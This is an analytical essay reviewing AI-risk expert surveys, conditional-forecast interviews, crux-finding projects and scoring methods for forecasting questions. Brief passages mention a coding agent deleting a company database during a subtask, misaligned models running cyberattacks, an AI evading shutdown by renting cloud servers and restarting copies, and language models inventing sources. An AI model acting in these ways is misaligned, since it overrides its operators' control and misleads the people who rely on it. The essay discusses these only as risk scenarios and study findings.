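The study covered 24 types of risk, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no further measures aimed at AI risk, and in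 "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk and how responsible each was for dealing with it. The actors included AI developers, governments and other rule-makers, users, and members of the public affected by AI. The experts rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy as well.

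Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings, each other's comments, and an AI-generated summary of those comments. This is richer feedback than most Delphi panels get. Some experts disputed points in it. The summary for misaligned AI mentioned a view that AI has no real goals, and one expert replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while carrying out a subtask is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters.

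Of the 18 risks that the experts, on average, gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, these five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval for the average | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
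| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The order means little because the five average severities lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but the chance of catastrophe also stayed above 10% for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%), and it did not fall below 5% for any risk.

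The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists the 18 risks first among its findings. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. They also say that the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, which can't be calculated by adding up the risks because the outcomes are probably correlated.

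The expected *number* of catastrophes, though, is the sum of their probabilities, however the risks are correlated. Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more give an expected total of at least 2.1 by 2030 under business as usual. Some of these would be the same disaster counted twice, since an AI-assisted biological attack could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Even so, a person who held the panel's average views should expect the next few years to be very rough. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that would count 20% and 2% as consistent.

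The experts thought AI users and affected members of the public were the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The companies that supply computing power and data mostly got a 2. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on those who make and enforce the rules, again with medians of 4 or 5 for most risks. The groups they expect to prevent harm are therefore mostly different from the groups they consider most exposed to it.

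### Did this panel converge?

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how far the answers moved from one round to the next. Readers can therefore see how much the experts agreed, but not whether the Delphi process produced that agreement. The study's data are public, so someone could calculate the change if the data include all three rounds.

The result would be hard to interpret. The questionnaire was pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers to save time, so an expert who skipped through the third round looks the same as one who reread every comment and kept the same answers. The paper also doesn't compare the answers of the 58 people who left with those of the people who stayed.

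The experts' comments show that at least some of them reconsidered. One had thought schools and universities were minimally exposed to risks from AI agents interacting with one another, but after reading the other comments raised the rating to "highly vulnerable", citing the sensitive student records that such systems could combine or leak. Another, who thought every kind of actor was highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". Saeri and colleagues chose these excerpts partly for their clarity and variety, so we can't tell from them how common either reaction was.

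### Where the experts disagreed

For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted consensus when at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. Among the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81% reached consensus. Among those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"), only 14% did. The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

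Some of this contrast may come from the rule itself. If the median on a five-point scale is 5, more than half of the answers must be 5, so the item is already close to the 60% it needs. An item with a median of 3 can have far fewer answers at its median. If 62 experts out of 100 choose 5, 30 choose 4 and eight choose 3, they have reached consensus. If 58 choose 3, 21 choose 2 and 21 choose 4, they haven't, although every answer is within one point of the median.

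It is also unclear which rule produced the figures. The supplement gives the second threshold as 50% instead of 60%, and any item with a median of 5 would automatically pass at 50%. The chart captions mention only the 90% condition. That condition is stricter for extreme ratings, because it counts only answers of 4 and 5 for an item with a median of 5, but answers of 2, 3 and 4 for an item with a median of 3. If Saeri and colleagues applied only this condition, the contrast between 81% and 14% is more impressive than it looks. The public data should show which rule they used.

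The researchers did not apply a consensus rule to the severity estimates. Among these, the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. The averages in the table don't show this disagreement, and the 95% intervals don't show it directly, because they describe uncertainty about the average rather than the range of opinion.

They do allow a rough estimate of that range. About 120 experts said they knew about dangerous capabilities, and the interval for their average is 9.5 points wide. This implies a standard deviation of around 25 points between individuals (9.5 ÷ 3.92 × √120 ≈ 27, or a little less if some dropped out). Since probabilities can't be below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average of 21.5% means the answers were lopsided, with many experts well below the average and a minority far above it.

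Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a catastrophe. The threshold for financial harm was $100 billion. Some experts treated this as $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the total over the five years, and argued that AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks had already passed that level. Another expert noted that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. This expert thought such a loss was quite compatible with a flourishing future, and called the question severely flawed.

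An expert who adds up ongoing losses in this way could give a risk an 80% chance of "catastrophe", while one who imagines a single disaster with a million deaths could give it 2%, even if both expect the same events over the next five years. The comments don't show how many experts read the scale each way, but the ambiguity remained after three rounds of feedback.

Definitions also complicate the arguments about responsibility, which Saeri and colleagues consider largely a matter of values. One expert kept regulators' rating at "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for crimes in the way a criminal is. Another, considering AI that works worse for some groups, raised regulators' rating to "highly responsible" because only they can set binding standards. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so the two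 experts could have emphasized different parts of the definition and may still agree about what regulators should do.

Other disputes are more clearly about values. One expert argued that the makers of chatbots should not have to protect call-centre workers, just as the makers of solar panels don't have to look after coal miners. In this expert's view, that responsibility belongs to the companies that adopt the technology. Someone could accept every fact about call centres and still think the makers owe the workers something.

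Some apparent disputes about values turn out to depend on a fact. One expert objected that the rest of the panel had given developers of general-purpose AI too much responsibility for stopping it from polluting the information ecosystem, because the panel misunderstood how far developers are technically able to do so. Engineers could test what developers are able to prevent, and the results might change how people divide the responsibility.

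### How much weight the study can bear

Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method exposes these disagreements "rather than resolves" them, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better. This is consistent with the wide differences that remained at the end. But without figures for each round, nobody can tell how much disagreement the process had resolved by then.

The choice of participants also matters, because it probably pushes the estimates of catastrophe up. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a survey on its risks, and more likely to have made those risks their career. The survey also assigned each risk to the people who had chosen to specialise in it.

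At least one result suggests that specialists don't always inflate their own subject. People's overreliance on AI came eighth out of 24 when all 272 experts picked their top three concerns, but only twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people outside the field may give more weight to dramatic or familiar risks, although the two questions also measured different things.

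The panel's makeup seriously limits how much we can learn from it about the true level of risk. Its members were specialists in AI risk rather than superforecasters, who tend to give much lower estimates for extreme outcomes, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America.

They matter less for someone looking for cruxes, who needs to know where people disagree and why. The main problem then is that the sample is too uniform. Somebody who thinks the subject is overblown is unlikely to have spent two years working on it or to sit through three questionnaires. So the panel probably disagrees less than the wider field does, and some of the most important disagreements may be missing.

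### What to do with the disagreement that remains

Experts who keep a minority view to the end are a good source of cruxes, but their comments need sorting. Such an expert has probably noticed something the others missed, relied on a premise they don't share, or read the question differently. It is worth ruling out a different reading first, because the $20 billion comments show that experts can still be reading a question differently when a study ends.

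In the comments on misaligned AI, one expert expected that by 2030 models would reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours, and that a misaligned model could use this ability for long, sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow AI systems instead of a single superintelligence, and so gave more weight to moderate harms and less to the extremes. Others doubted that present kinds of AI could have goals of their own.

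Learning how long a task AI can complete might change the minds of only some of these experts, though it is a natural crux to propose because researchers can measure it. The expert who expects many narrow systems could accept that models will manage 80-hour tasks and still expect scattered, moderate harm. The doubters might want to see a model pursue an aim that nobody gave it. The questionnaire asked the experts to justify their ratings, and many did so at length, but it didn't ask what evidence would change those ratings.

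## Turning a disagreement into questions that can be answered

The experts' comments on misaligned AI show where they disagree, but not how to settle the disagreement. Turning a disagreement into a forecasting question requires a deadline and *resolution criteria*, which are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the answer is yes or no.

A question needs both a deadline and criteria that specify what evidence will count and, if that evidence needs interpreting, who will interpret it. Without such criteria, two people could wait until 2030 to learn whether researchers had made "major progress" in understanding how AI models work, read the same papers, and still disagree about whether the progress was major.

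### Argument maps and ranked lists

One way to begin is to diagram the argument. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of contested hypotheses about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Its arrows show which claims bear on which others. The MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) project later expanded the diagram into a software model that can take people's probabilities and calculate what follows from them.

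A map like this helps two people find where their reasoning diverges. But one of the hypotheses is that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and someone still has to write a test for whether that has happened. Without one, people who disagree about the hypothesis now could also disagree, years later, about whether a jump had happened.

Another approach is to ask experts to propose questions and then rate them. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues did this with a Delphi process in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020). They invited 32 experts, and 15 answered a questionnaire about what researchers who forecast AI progress should work on. The facilitators merged duplicates and grouped the rest by theme, and 12 of the experts then rated each question from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The average ratings were 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility. High priorities included how to check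 forecasts when only some of the answers are known, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good the existing measures of AI performance are.

With 12 raters, one person changing a score from 1 to 5 moves the average by a third of a point, so small differences in rank mean little. The bigger limitation is that these are topics for research programmes, not questions with a yes or no answer. An expert can also rate a question 5 for importance without saying what they would believe given each answer.

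### The conditional-trees interview

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get an event, a date and an effect on belief out of a single conversation. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested an interview of about an hour with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The interview goes as follows:

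1. The expert gives a probability for the ultimate question, taking everything into account. The interviewer should not accept an answer such as "very likely, if we do nothing", because that is already a conditional forecast.
2. The expert spends five to ten minutes thinking of events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise this probability the most. Each event must be at least 10% likely.
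3. The interviewer reads the list back, and the expert chooses the best event or combines several.
4. The expert gives a conditional forecast, which is the probability of extinction if the chosen event happens.
5. They repeat the exercise for a later date, such as 2050, and then for a third, such as 2070.

Experts who started with a very high probability sometimes looked for events that would lower it instead.

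Three of the resulting prompts share a label and appear to come from the same expert. In the first, AI systems lock many people out of an important part of administrative life by 2030, as a blacklist might, and the response is inadequate. In the second, powerful AI systems that control things in the physical world cause deaths by 2050, and the policy response is too weak. In the third, nobody has built an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) by 2070. Across all the interviews, an event multiplied the expert's estimate by 1.89 on average, for example from 10% to about 19%.

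This traces only one path through the tree, on which every event happens. A full tree also needs a forecast for every other combination of outcomes. Seven superforecasters later filled in a full tree with four questions, which has 16 endpoints because each question doubles the number. McCaslin and colleagues also published a simpler version with two of the questions. One is whether, by 2030, a panel of experts will consider an extinction-level pathogen feasible and fairly cheap to make. The other is whether, by 2050, AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people without prompting an effective response. The superforecasters' average estimate of the chance of extinction was initially 0.94%. They gave a 2.8% chance that both answers would be "yes", in which case their estimate would rise to 6.2%. If both were "no", it would fall by about half.

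The 10% floor is meant to exclude questions whose answers are almost certain in advance. Even so, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than likelier, duller ones. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their technique encouraged this, which makes sense because they asked for the event that would move the expert *most*. They also didn't ask how likely the expert thought each event was, though they later added this question to the script. Without that estimate, an interviewer can't tell whether an event meets the 10% floor.

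Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Suppose someone gives extinction a 1% chance, a certain warning sign a 20% chance, and extinction after the warning sign a 10% chance. The warning sign followed by extinction then has a 2% chance (0.2 × 0.1), twice the 1% they gave for extinction overall. One interviewee gave incoherent probabilities for three events, and the superforecasters often made this mistake at first too. The survey software checked for it and prompted them to revise.

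The choice of experts affects which cruxes turn up. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, so most of the prompts describe what would make worried people more worried. Still, the prompts appear to be mostly new. One of the researchers compared 31 prompts about alignment with the questions on popular forecasting platforms and judged that those questions wholly or mostly captured only two.

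### From a prompt to a wording

The interviews led to 75 questions, by the institute's count, although its appendix lists 15 of them as "not completed", three because they were too similar to others. Eight people wrote the questions, since few of the experts had much practice at writing them. For each prompt, the writer drafted several versions and imagined cases in which the answer would be "yes" even though the expert's fear had not come true, or "no" even though it had. The writers also considered how easy the answer would be to check and how much effort forecasters would need to put in. If an answer looked too certain in advance, they could move a threshold or drop a condition.

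The expert's prompt about blacklists described a "warning shot" in which AI locks lots of people out of control of "their own destiny" in an important administrative domain. It had to cause significant harm and meet with an insufficient response, such as security theatre. In the final wording, the answer is "yes" if AI systems do at least one of five things in any country by 2030:

| Area | Threshold | Comparison given to forecasters |
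|---|---|---|
| Money | At least 1% of people lose access to all or a non-trivial part of their assets for a year, or domestic account holders lose access to assets worth 0.5% of GDP for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime |
| Voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy can't take part in a national election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony |
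| Movement | More than 3% of residents face travel restrictions for three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Internet | More than 10% of people lose access to all or part of it for three months | None |
| Housing and jobs | The law bars more than 5% of citizens from certain homes or jobs for a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex-offender registry |

Someone could now check most of this against public records, but the wording no longer requires significant harm. The 800,000 British accounts are equivalent to about 1.2% of the country's population. If each had belonged to a different person and an automated fraud detector had frozen them all for a year, the answer would have been "yes". Many people would consider that a banking scandal and not a step towards extinction. By contrast, an AI system that wrongly cut a tenth of a country off from public health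 care wouldn't count, because health care isn't on the list.

The wording also leaves out the insufficient response, which may matter more. A reader of the study's online summary pointed out that a warning shot could alarm governments and the public so much that the risk of extinction falls. The expert's version avoids this objection by specifying a poor response. A forecaster who sees only the final version has to weigh the event as evidence that AI is dangerous against the possibility that it might prompt people to make AI safer. The question still scored highest of the 2030 questions with both experts and superforecasters.

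For the same expert's 2050 prompt, the writers kept the condition about the response. The answer is "yes" only if a panel of experts judges that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. Nobody can measure that chance directly, and nobody has yet chosen the panel. The writers had to choose between losing part of the expert's meaning and relying on somebody's judgement to preserve it. Another of their questions depends on whether the researcher Joe Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that a certain kind of planning, strategically aware AI exists.

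### How wordings go wrong

Sometimes the measurable question is far from what the expert meant. One expert's prompt was that there would be no progress on AI regulation or public discussion by 2030. The final question is whether private investment in AI exceeds $500 billion and keeps growing, and whether fewer than 70% of people in a typical surveyed country think AI has mostly been bad for society. The answer could be "yes" even if governments everywhere passed strict AI laws.

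The writers can also make an event more or less extreme. In one prompt, the heads of safety teams at leading AI organisations say that an AGI trained with existing techniques would have a 95% chance of causing extinction. The final question requires a median answer of only just over 50%. Another expert imagined AI doubling the rate of economic growth, which would mean 4% a year for an economy that normally grows by 2%. The final question requires the US or EU economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, so the answer would be "no" even if AI tripled that normal rate.

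Combined conditions cause a different problem. Of the 25 questions about alignment, ten joined two themes, eight of them with "and". McCaslin and colleagues think most of the very best questions probably combine conditions, because two weak signals together can make a strong one. But forecasters may not know what to make of a "no". The answer to one question is "yes" only if, soon after the world has spent a trillion dollars on computing power for AI, most of a panel of experts thinks alignment is difficult *and* the US Congress pays little attention to it. A "no" could mean that alignment turned out to be easy, that it is hard but politicians are taking it seriously, or that nobody spent the money.

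The question about aligned AGI has this problem in reverse. The answer is "yes" if, by 2070, no AI system has both passed certain tests of knowledge and programming and convinced safety researchers that it is aligned. That could happen because AI progress stalled or because powerful systems exist that nobody can trust. On average, a "yes" would make the worried experts more worried and the superforecasters slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have pictured a world with no AGI of any kind. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about risk comes from the two groups imagining different events.

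Careful readers can disagree about what a single phrase means. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 2023 project that produced the question about whether METR would find dangerous capabilities. One of the question's criteria is that the AI can avoid being switched off "in the wild", outside a controlled environment. After the institute published a summary, one reader asked whether it would be enough for an AI to rent servers from several cloud companies and start a new copy whenever someone shut one down, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters and run there. The reader thought the second would be far harder than meeting the other criteria and, by human standards, would take a team of engineers.

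People who agree about AI could give very different probabilities because they read the question differently, as with the $100 billion threshold in the Delphi study. A facilitator can catch this by asking forecasters to describe a case that would barely count as a "yes", and comparing these descriptions before comparing their probabilities.

Another reader had a similar complaint about the question of when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The reader couldn't tell whether this included a world in which people choose to follow AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests, or one in which people gradually enhance themselves until they become artificial intelligences. Some people would welcome those futures, so we can learn little about how worried someone is from the date they give.

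### Choosing which questions to study

The 2023 project brought 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics together to look for cruxes directly. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. Participants also proposed cruxes on an online forum. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas.

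Spending an hour on each idea would have taken every participant more than six working weeks, so Rosenberg and colleagues filtered the ideas first. Every two weeks they picked about 11 of the most promising, 33 in all, and quickly turned them into forecasting questions. Participants spent around ten minutes on each question. The researchers then rewrote the best ones more rigorously, and participants studied four for about an hour each. At those rates, the forecasts took each person about nine and a half hours.

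The researchers made the largest cut first, using their own judgement. They dropped nearly seven in eight ideas before anyone had made a forecast about them. This was probably unavoidable, but they could have dropped a good crux because it sounded unpromising.

Quick forecasts may not be a reliable filter either. In the conditional-trees study, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and two months later they spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. For the 2030 questions, the informativeness scores from the two rounds were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The question of whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would double every two years scored zero with every superforecaster in the quick round but came second among the 2030 questions in the slow one. Haste doesn't explain all of the difference, because the researchers had reworded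 some questions between rounds and the world had changed. Scores for the later dates were much more consistent, though mostly because the same one or two questions stood out both times.

To save the experts' time, the researchers had five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well rank the questions for them. For 2030, the colleagues' rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the scores the experts later gave. As a check, the researchers had added a question about AI buying goods autonomously, picked at random from those that both the colleagues and the superforecasters had ranked in the bottom half. The experts scored it second among the 2030 questions. Only four or five experts answered each of these questions, so this may be partly chance, but it suggests that some of the questions the researchers discarded were better than the ones they kept.

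Participants in the 2023 project had ten minutes rather than one and answered for themselves, so its filter may have worked better. An easy safeguard is to carry a few randomly chosen rejects through to the final round, as the conditional-trees team did. If the rejects do as well as the questions that passed, the filter isn't working.

### Writing questions with language models

All this takes a lot of work. The conditional-trees team conducted 24 interviews and drafted and reviewed dozens of questions, and each superforecaster then needed more than four hours to judge the 13 on the shortlist. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to judge questions, so the researchers gave them surveys with only three or six questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two finished questions, and suggest that language models could do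 some of the writing or filtering.

Models can already write questions in bulk. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, to write 1,000 questions that would resolve by the end of 2028, based on a few sample questions and some topic labels. The same model then screened the questions for clear resolution criteria, but this is a weak check because a model may miss the same ambiguity twice.

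Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) described a more careful system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had an AI agent with web access draft up to seven rough questions from each. A second agent added resolution criteria. Other agents then checked whether each question was worth forecasting, whether it was unambiguous, and whether an AI agent could find the answer. They kept only the questions that got the top rating on all three. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 of the 14,073 questions remained, or about one in nine.

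Without web access, the models wrote questions that sounded plausible but made no sense, such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its organisers had already postponed it to 2026. They also invented sources for the answers.

An expert forecaster checked a random sample of 100 finished questions and found that three had no valid answer under their own criteria. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions have this fault, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose questions are written and edited by people. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus, but it is unlikely to be much worse. In a separate sample of 149 questions, expert forecasters accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. More capable models also predicted the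 answers more accurately, which suggests that most of the questions took skill to answer.

The system can find the answers too. It got four of the 100 questions wrong, including two that it should have cancelled. The human expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 by hand would take about 325 hours.

These questions were much easier to write than the ones about AI risk. They all resolved within about three months and covered subjects such as regulation, markets, court cases and hurricanes, where official sources usually publish a clear answer. The system started from a news story, so it could write whatever questions were easiest to draw from it and didn't have to preserve anyone's meaning. Bosse and colleagues also didn't test whether any answer would change a person's mind about a larger question.

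Their strictest check could even hinder a search for cruxes. It accepts a question only if an AI agent will almost certainly be able to find the answer, so it would probably reject the one about a million deaths, which depends on a panel's opinion of how well the world responded. Models may be more useful for a narrower task. Given an expert's prompt and a draft question, a model could list cases that fit one but not the other, such as the frozen British bank accounts, and the expert could then say which matter.

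## Ranking questions by how far their answers would move beliefs

To decide which questions deserve the most attention, the Forecasting Research Institute calculates a score from people's probability estimates. Each person gives their current estimate for the ultimate question U, the chance that the crux c turns out "yes", and the estimate for U they would hold if it did. Their estimate for U after a "no" can be calculated from these three, because the "yes" and "no" estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the current one.

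Rosenberg and colleagues use a score based on logarithms because they think a smaller move in percentage points is often more significant than a larger one. The simplest score, the average number of percentage points by which a person expects to move, would treat a rise from 15% to 18% as 30 times as important as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, although the second rise doubles the estimate and the first increases it by only a fifth.

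### Measuring what an answer is worth

If someone gives an event a probability of p and it happens, their *surprise* is log₂(1/p), measured in bits. This is 1 bit for an event they thought 50% likely, 2 bits for one they thought 25% likely, and about 6.6 bits for one they thought 1% likely. *Entropy* is the surprise they should expect, on average, from finding out whether U happens:

H(U) = P(U) × log₂(1/P(U)) + P(not U) × log₂(1/P(not U))

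Entropy is 1 bit for someone at 50% and close to zero for someone who is nearly sure either way, so it measures uncertainty.

Now suppose the person learns that the answer to the crux is "yes". The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far this moves them. It is the extra surprise they would expect, judging by their new estimate, if they had kept the old one:

D(yes) = P(U|c) × log₂[P(U|c) / P(U)] + P(not U|c) × log₂[P(not U|c) / P(not U)]

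D(no) is the same formula with "not c" in place of c. Either divergence is zero if the answer changes nothing, and positive otherwise. The *informativeness score*, which the institute calls "value of information", weights the two by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

Score = P(c) × D(yes) + P(not c) × D(no)

This also equals the amount by which the person expects their uncertainty about U to fall. To see why, split each logarithm of a ratio into a difference of two logarithms. The terms containing the new estimates add up to minus the average entropy after the answer. The terms containing the old estimate add up to the present entropy, because the new estimates average out to the old one. So

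Score = H(U) − [P(c) × H(U|c) + P(not c) × H(U|not c)]

where H(U|c) is the entropy that remains after a "yes".

The divergence and the drop in entropy are equal only on average. A single answer can make someone less certain. For example, a person who was 99% sure of safety may become 97% sure. That person has learned something, so the divergence is positive, but their entropy has gone up. A footnote in the conditional-trees study by McCaslin and colleagues wrongly equates the two for a "yes" answer alone, though this doesn't affect the study's scores.

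Learning the answer to the ultimate question itself would remove all of the person's uncertainty, H(U), so H(U) is the highest possible score. Dividing the informativeness score by H(U) gives the *percent-of-maximum score*. The unit cancels out, which makes this score easier to compare between people.

### Two worked examples

Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of a good crux, one for a worried participant and one for a sceptic. In each, the participant thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be "yes". A "yes" would be good news for the worried participant and bad news for the sceptic.

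| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate, P(U) | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a "yes", P(c) | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate after a "yes" | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate after a "no" | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Entropy now | 0.811 bits | 0.0808 bits |
| Entropy after a "yes" | 0.335 bits | 0.2126 bits |
| Entropy after a "no" | 0.878 bits | 0.0382 bits |

For the worried participant, the current entropy is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits. The informativeness score is the difference, 0.042 bits, and 0.042 / 0.811 gives a percent-of-maximum score of 5.2%.

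The divergences give the same result. A "yes" moves this person by 0.178 bits and a "no" by 0.008 bits, and 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.042. A "no" is four times as likely, but it contributes much less to the score because it changes the estimate so little.

For the sceptic, the average entropy after the answer is 0.2 × 0.2126 + 0.8 × 0.0382 = 0.0731 bits. The informativeness score is therefore 0.0808 − 0.0731 = 0.0077 bits, or 9.5% of the maximum.

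The sceptic's crux has the higher percentage, but the worried participant expects to move much further, by an average of 7.5 percentage points compared with about one for the sceptic. The worried participant's raw score is also more than five times higher. The sceptic's percentage is higher because the sceptic started with less uncertainty, so a small reduction is a larger share of it. The percentage is suited to finding the best question for a given person, and the raw score to comparing how much two people would learn.

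Rosenberg and colleagues chose these examples to match their participants' best questions. For each person's highest-scoring question, the median score was 5.29% in the worried group and 9.53% among the sceptics, so even the best question typically left at least nine-tenths of a person's uncertainty in place. These figures are probably too high, because each person's top score was the highest of more than 30 rough scores, and the highest tends to be one that error has pushed up.

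### When an answer would bring two people together

Two people can learn a lot from an answer even if it doesn't reduce their disagreement on average. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 2%, and both think the answer to a question is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". A "yes" would raise their estimates to 30% and 3%, and a "no" would lower them to 10% and 1%. The question scores 6.5% of the maximum for the worried person and 2.7% for the sceptic, which would make it a good crux for both. But the gap between their estimates, now 18 points, would grow to 27 after a "yes" and shrink to 9 after a "no", so the average gap would still be 18.

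*Value of discrimination* is the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, when they learn the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by asking how much each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. This is the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one in each direction, and for estimates p and q it simplifies to

Disagreement = (p − q) × [log odds of p − log odds of q]

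The odds of p are p/(1 − p). A question is a *convergent crux* if the expected disagreement after it is answered is smaller than the present disagreement, and a *divergent crux* if it is larger.

The two people may disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the calculation needs a compromise between their probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues convert both probabilities to odds, multiply the odds together, and take the square root.

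The strongest convergent crux in their project was the METR question, on whether evaluators would find these dangerous abilities in a leading AI model by the end of 2030. They illustrate it with a sceptic and a worried participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael, whose result was the median among all pairs:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
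| Estimate if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The compromise probability is 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points. They calculate that disagreement falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure, then reduce the original 22.7-point gap by that percentage. On either calculation, the best convergent crux they found would narrow the expected gap by only about one point.

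If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. Their views would converge only if METR didn't find the abilities, and then almost entirely because Yael would become less worried.

Yael has no reason to expect even this much convergence. If we use her own 31.5% chance that METR finds the abilities, instead of the compromise figure, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from Blake's greater confidence that METR won't find them.

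This holds in general, because each person's later estimates must average out to their present one. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, the gap between them must also average out to its present size. Their expected disagreement can then stay the same or grow, but it can't shrink, even on the logarithmic measure. A convergent crux therefore requires two people to disagree about the crux as well as the ultimate question. Rosenberg and colleagues give an idealised case in which Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030. Learning whether it had would remove 99.3% of their disagreement. This requires Alice to give such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%.

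This suggests calculating more directly how far one side would move if the *other* side were right about the crux. The institute has begun to explore this under the name "counterpart credences". For example, weighting Yael's two later estimates by Blake's probabilities gives an average of 21.1%, down from 22.9%.

For a question to narrow a disagreement, people must disagree about the likely answer but roughly agree on what each answer would mean. One question in the project was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of catastrophe had halved. Riley, a worried participant, would lower a 30% estimate of the risk to 15% if this happened and raise it to about 34% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at one in a billion and would ignore the researchers either way. Riley gave the event a 20% chance, and Claire gave it 1%. The most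 likely result is that the researchers don't change their minds, Riley becomes more worried, and Claire's estimate stays the same. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would increase this pair's disagreement by about 10%, which made the question the strongest divergent crux of the project.

Pairing each of the 11 worried participants with each of the 11 sceptics gives 121 pairs. The METR question, counting both its ten-minute and hour-long versions, was the best convergent crux for 49 of them, and no other question was best for more than seven. Still, it left the disagreement unchanged in many pairs and widened it in a few. Some worried participants thought a "yes" would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

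### What each side most wanted to know

The median percent-of-maximum scores for some of the project's questions show how little the two sides' interests overlapped. All of these questions have a 2030 deadline:

| Question | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
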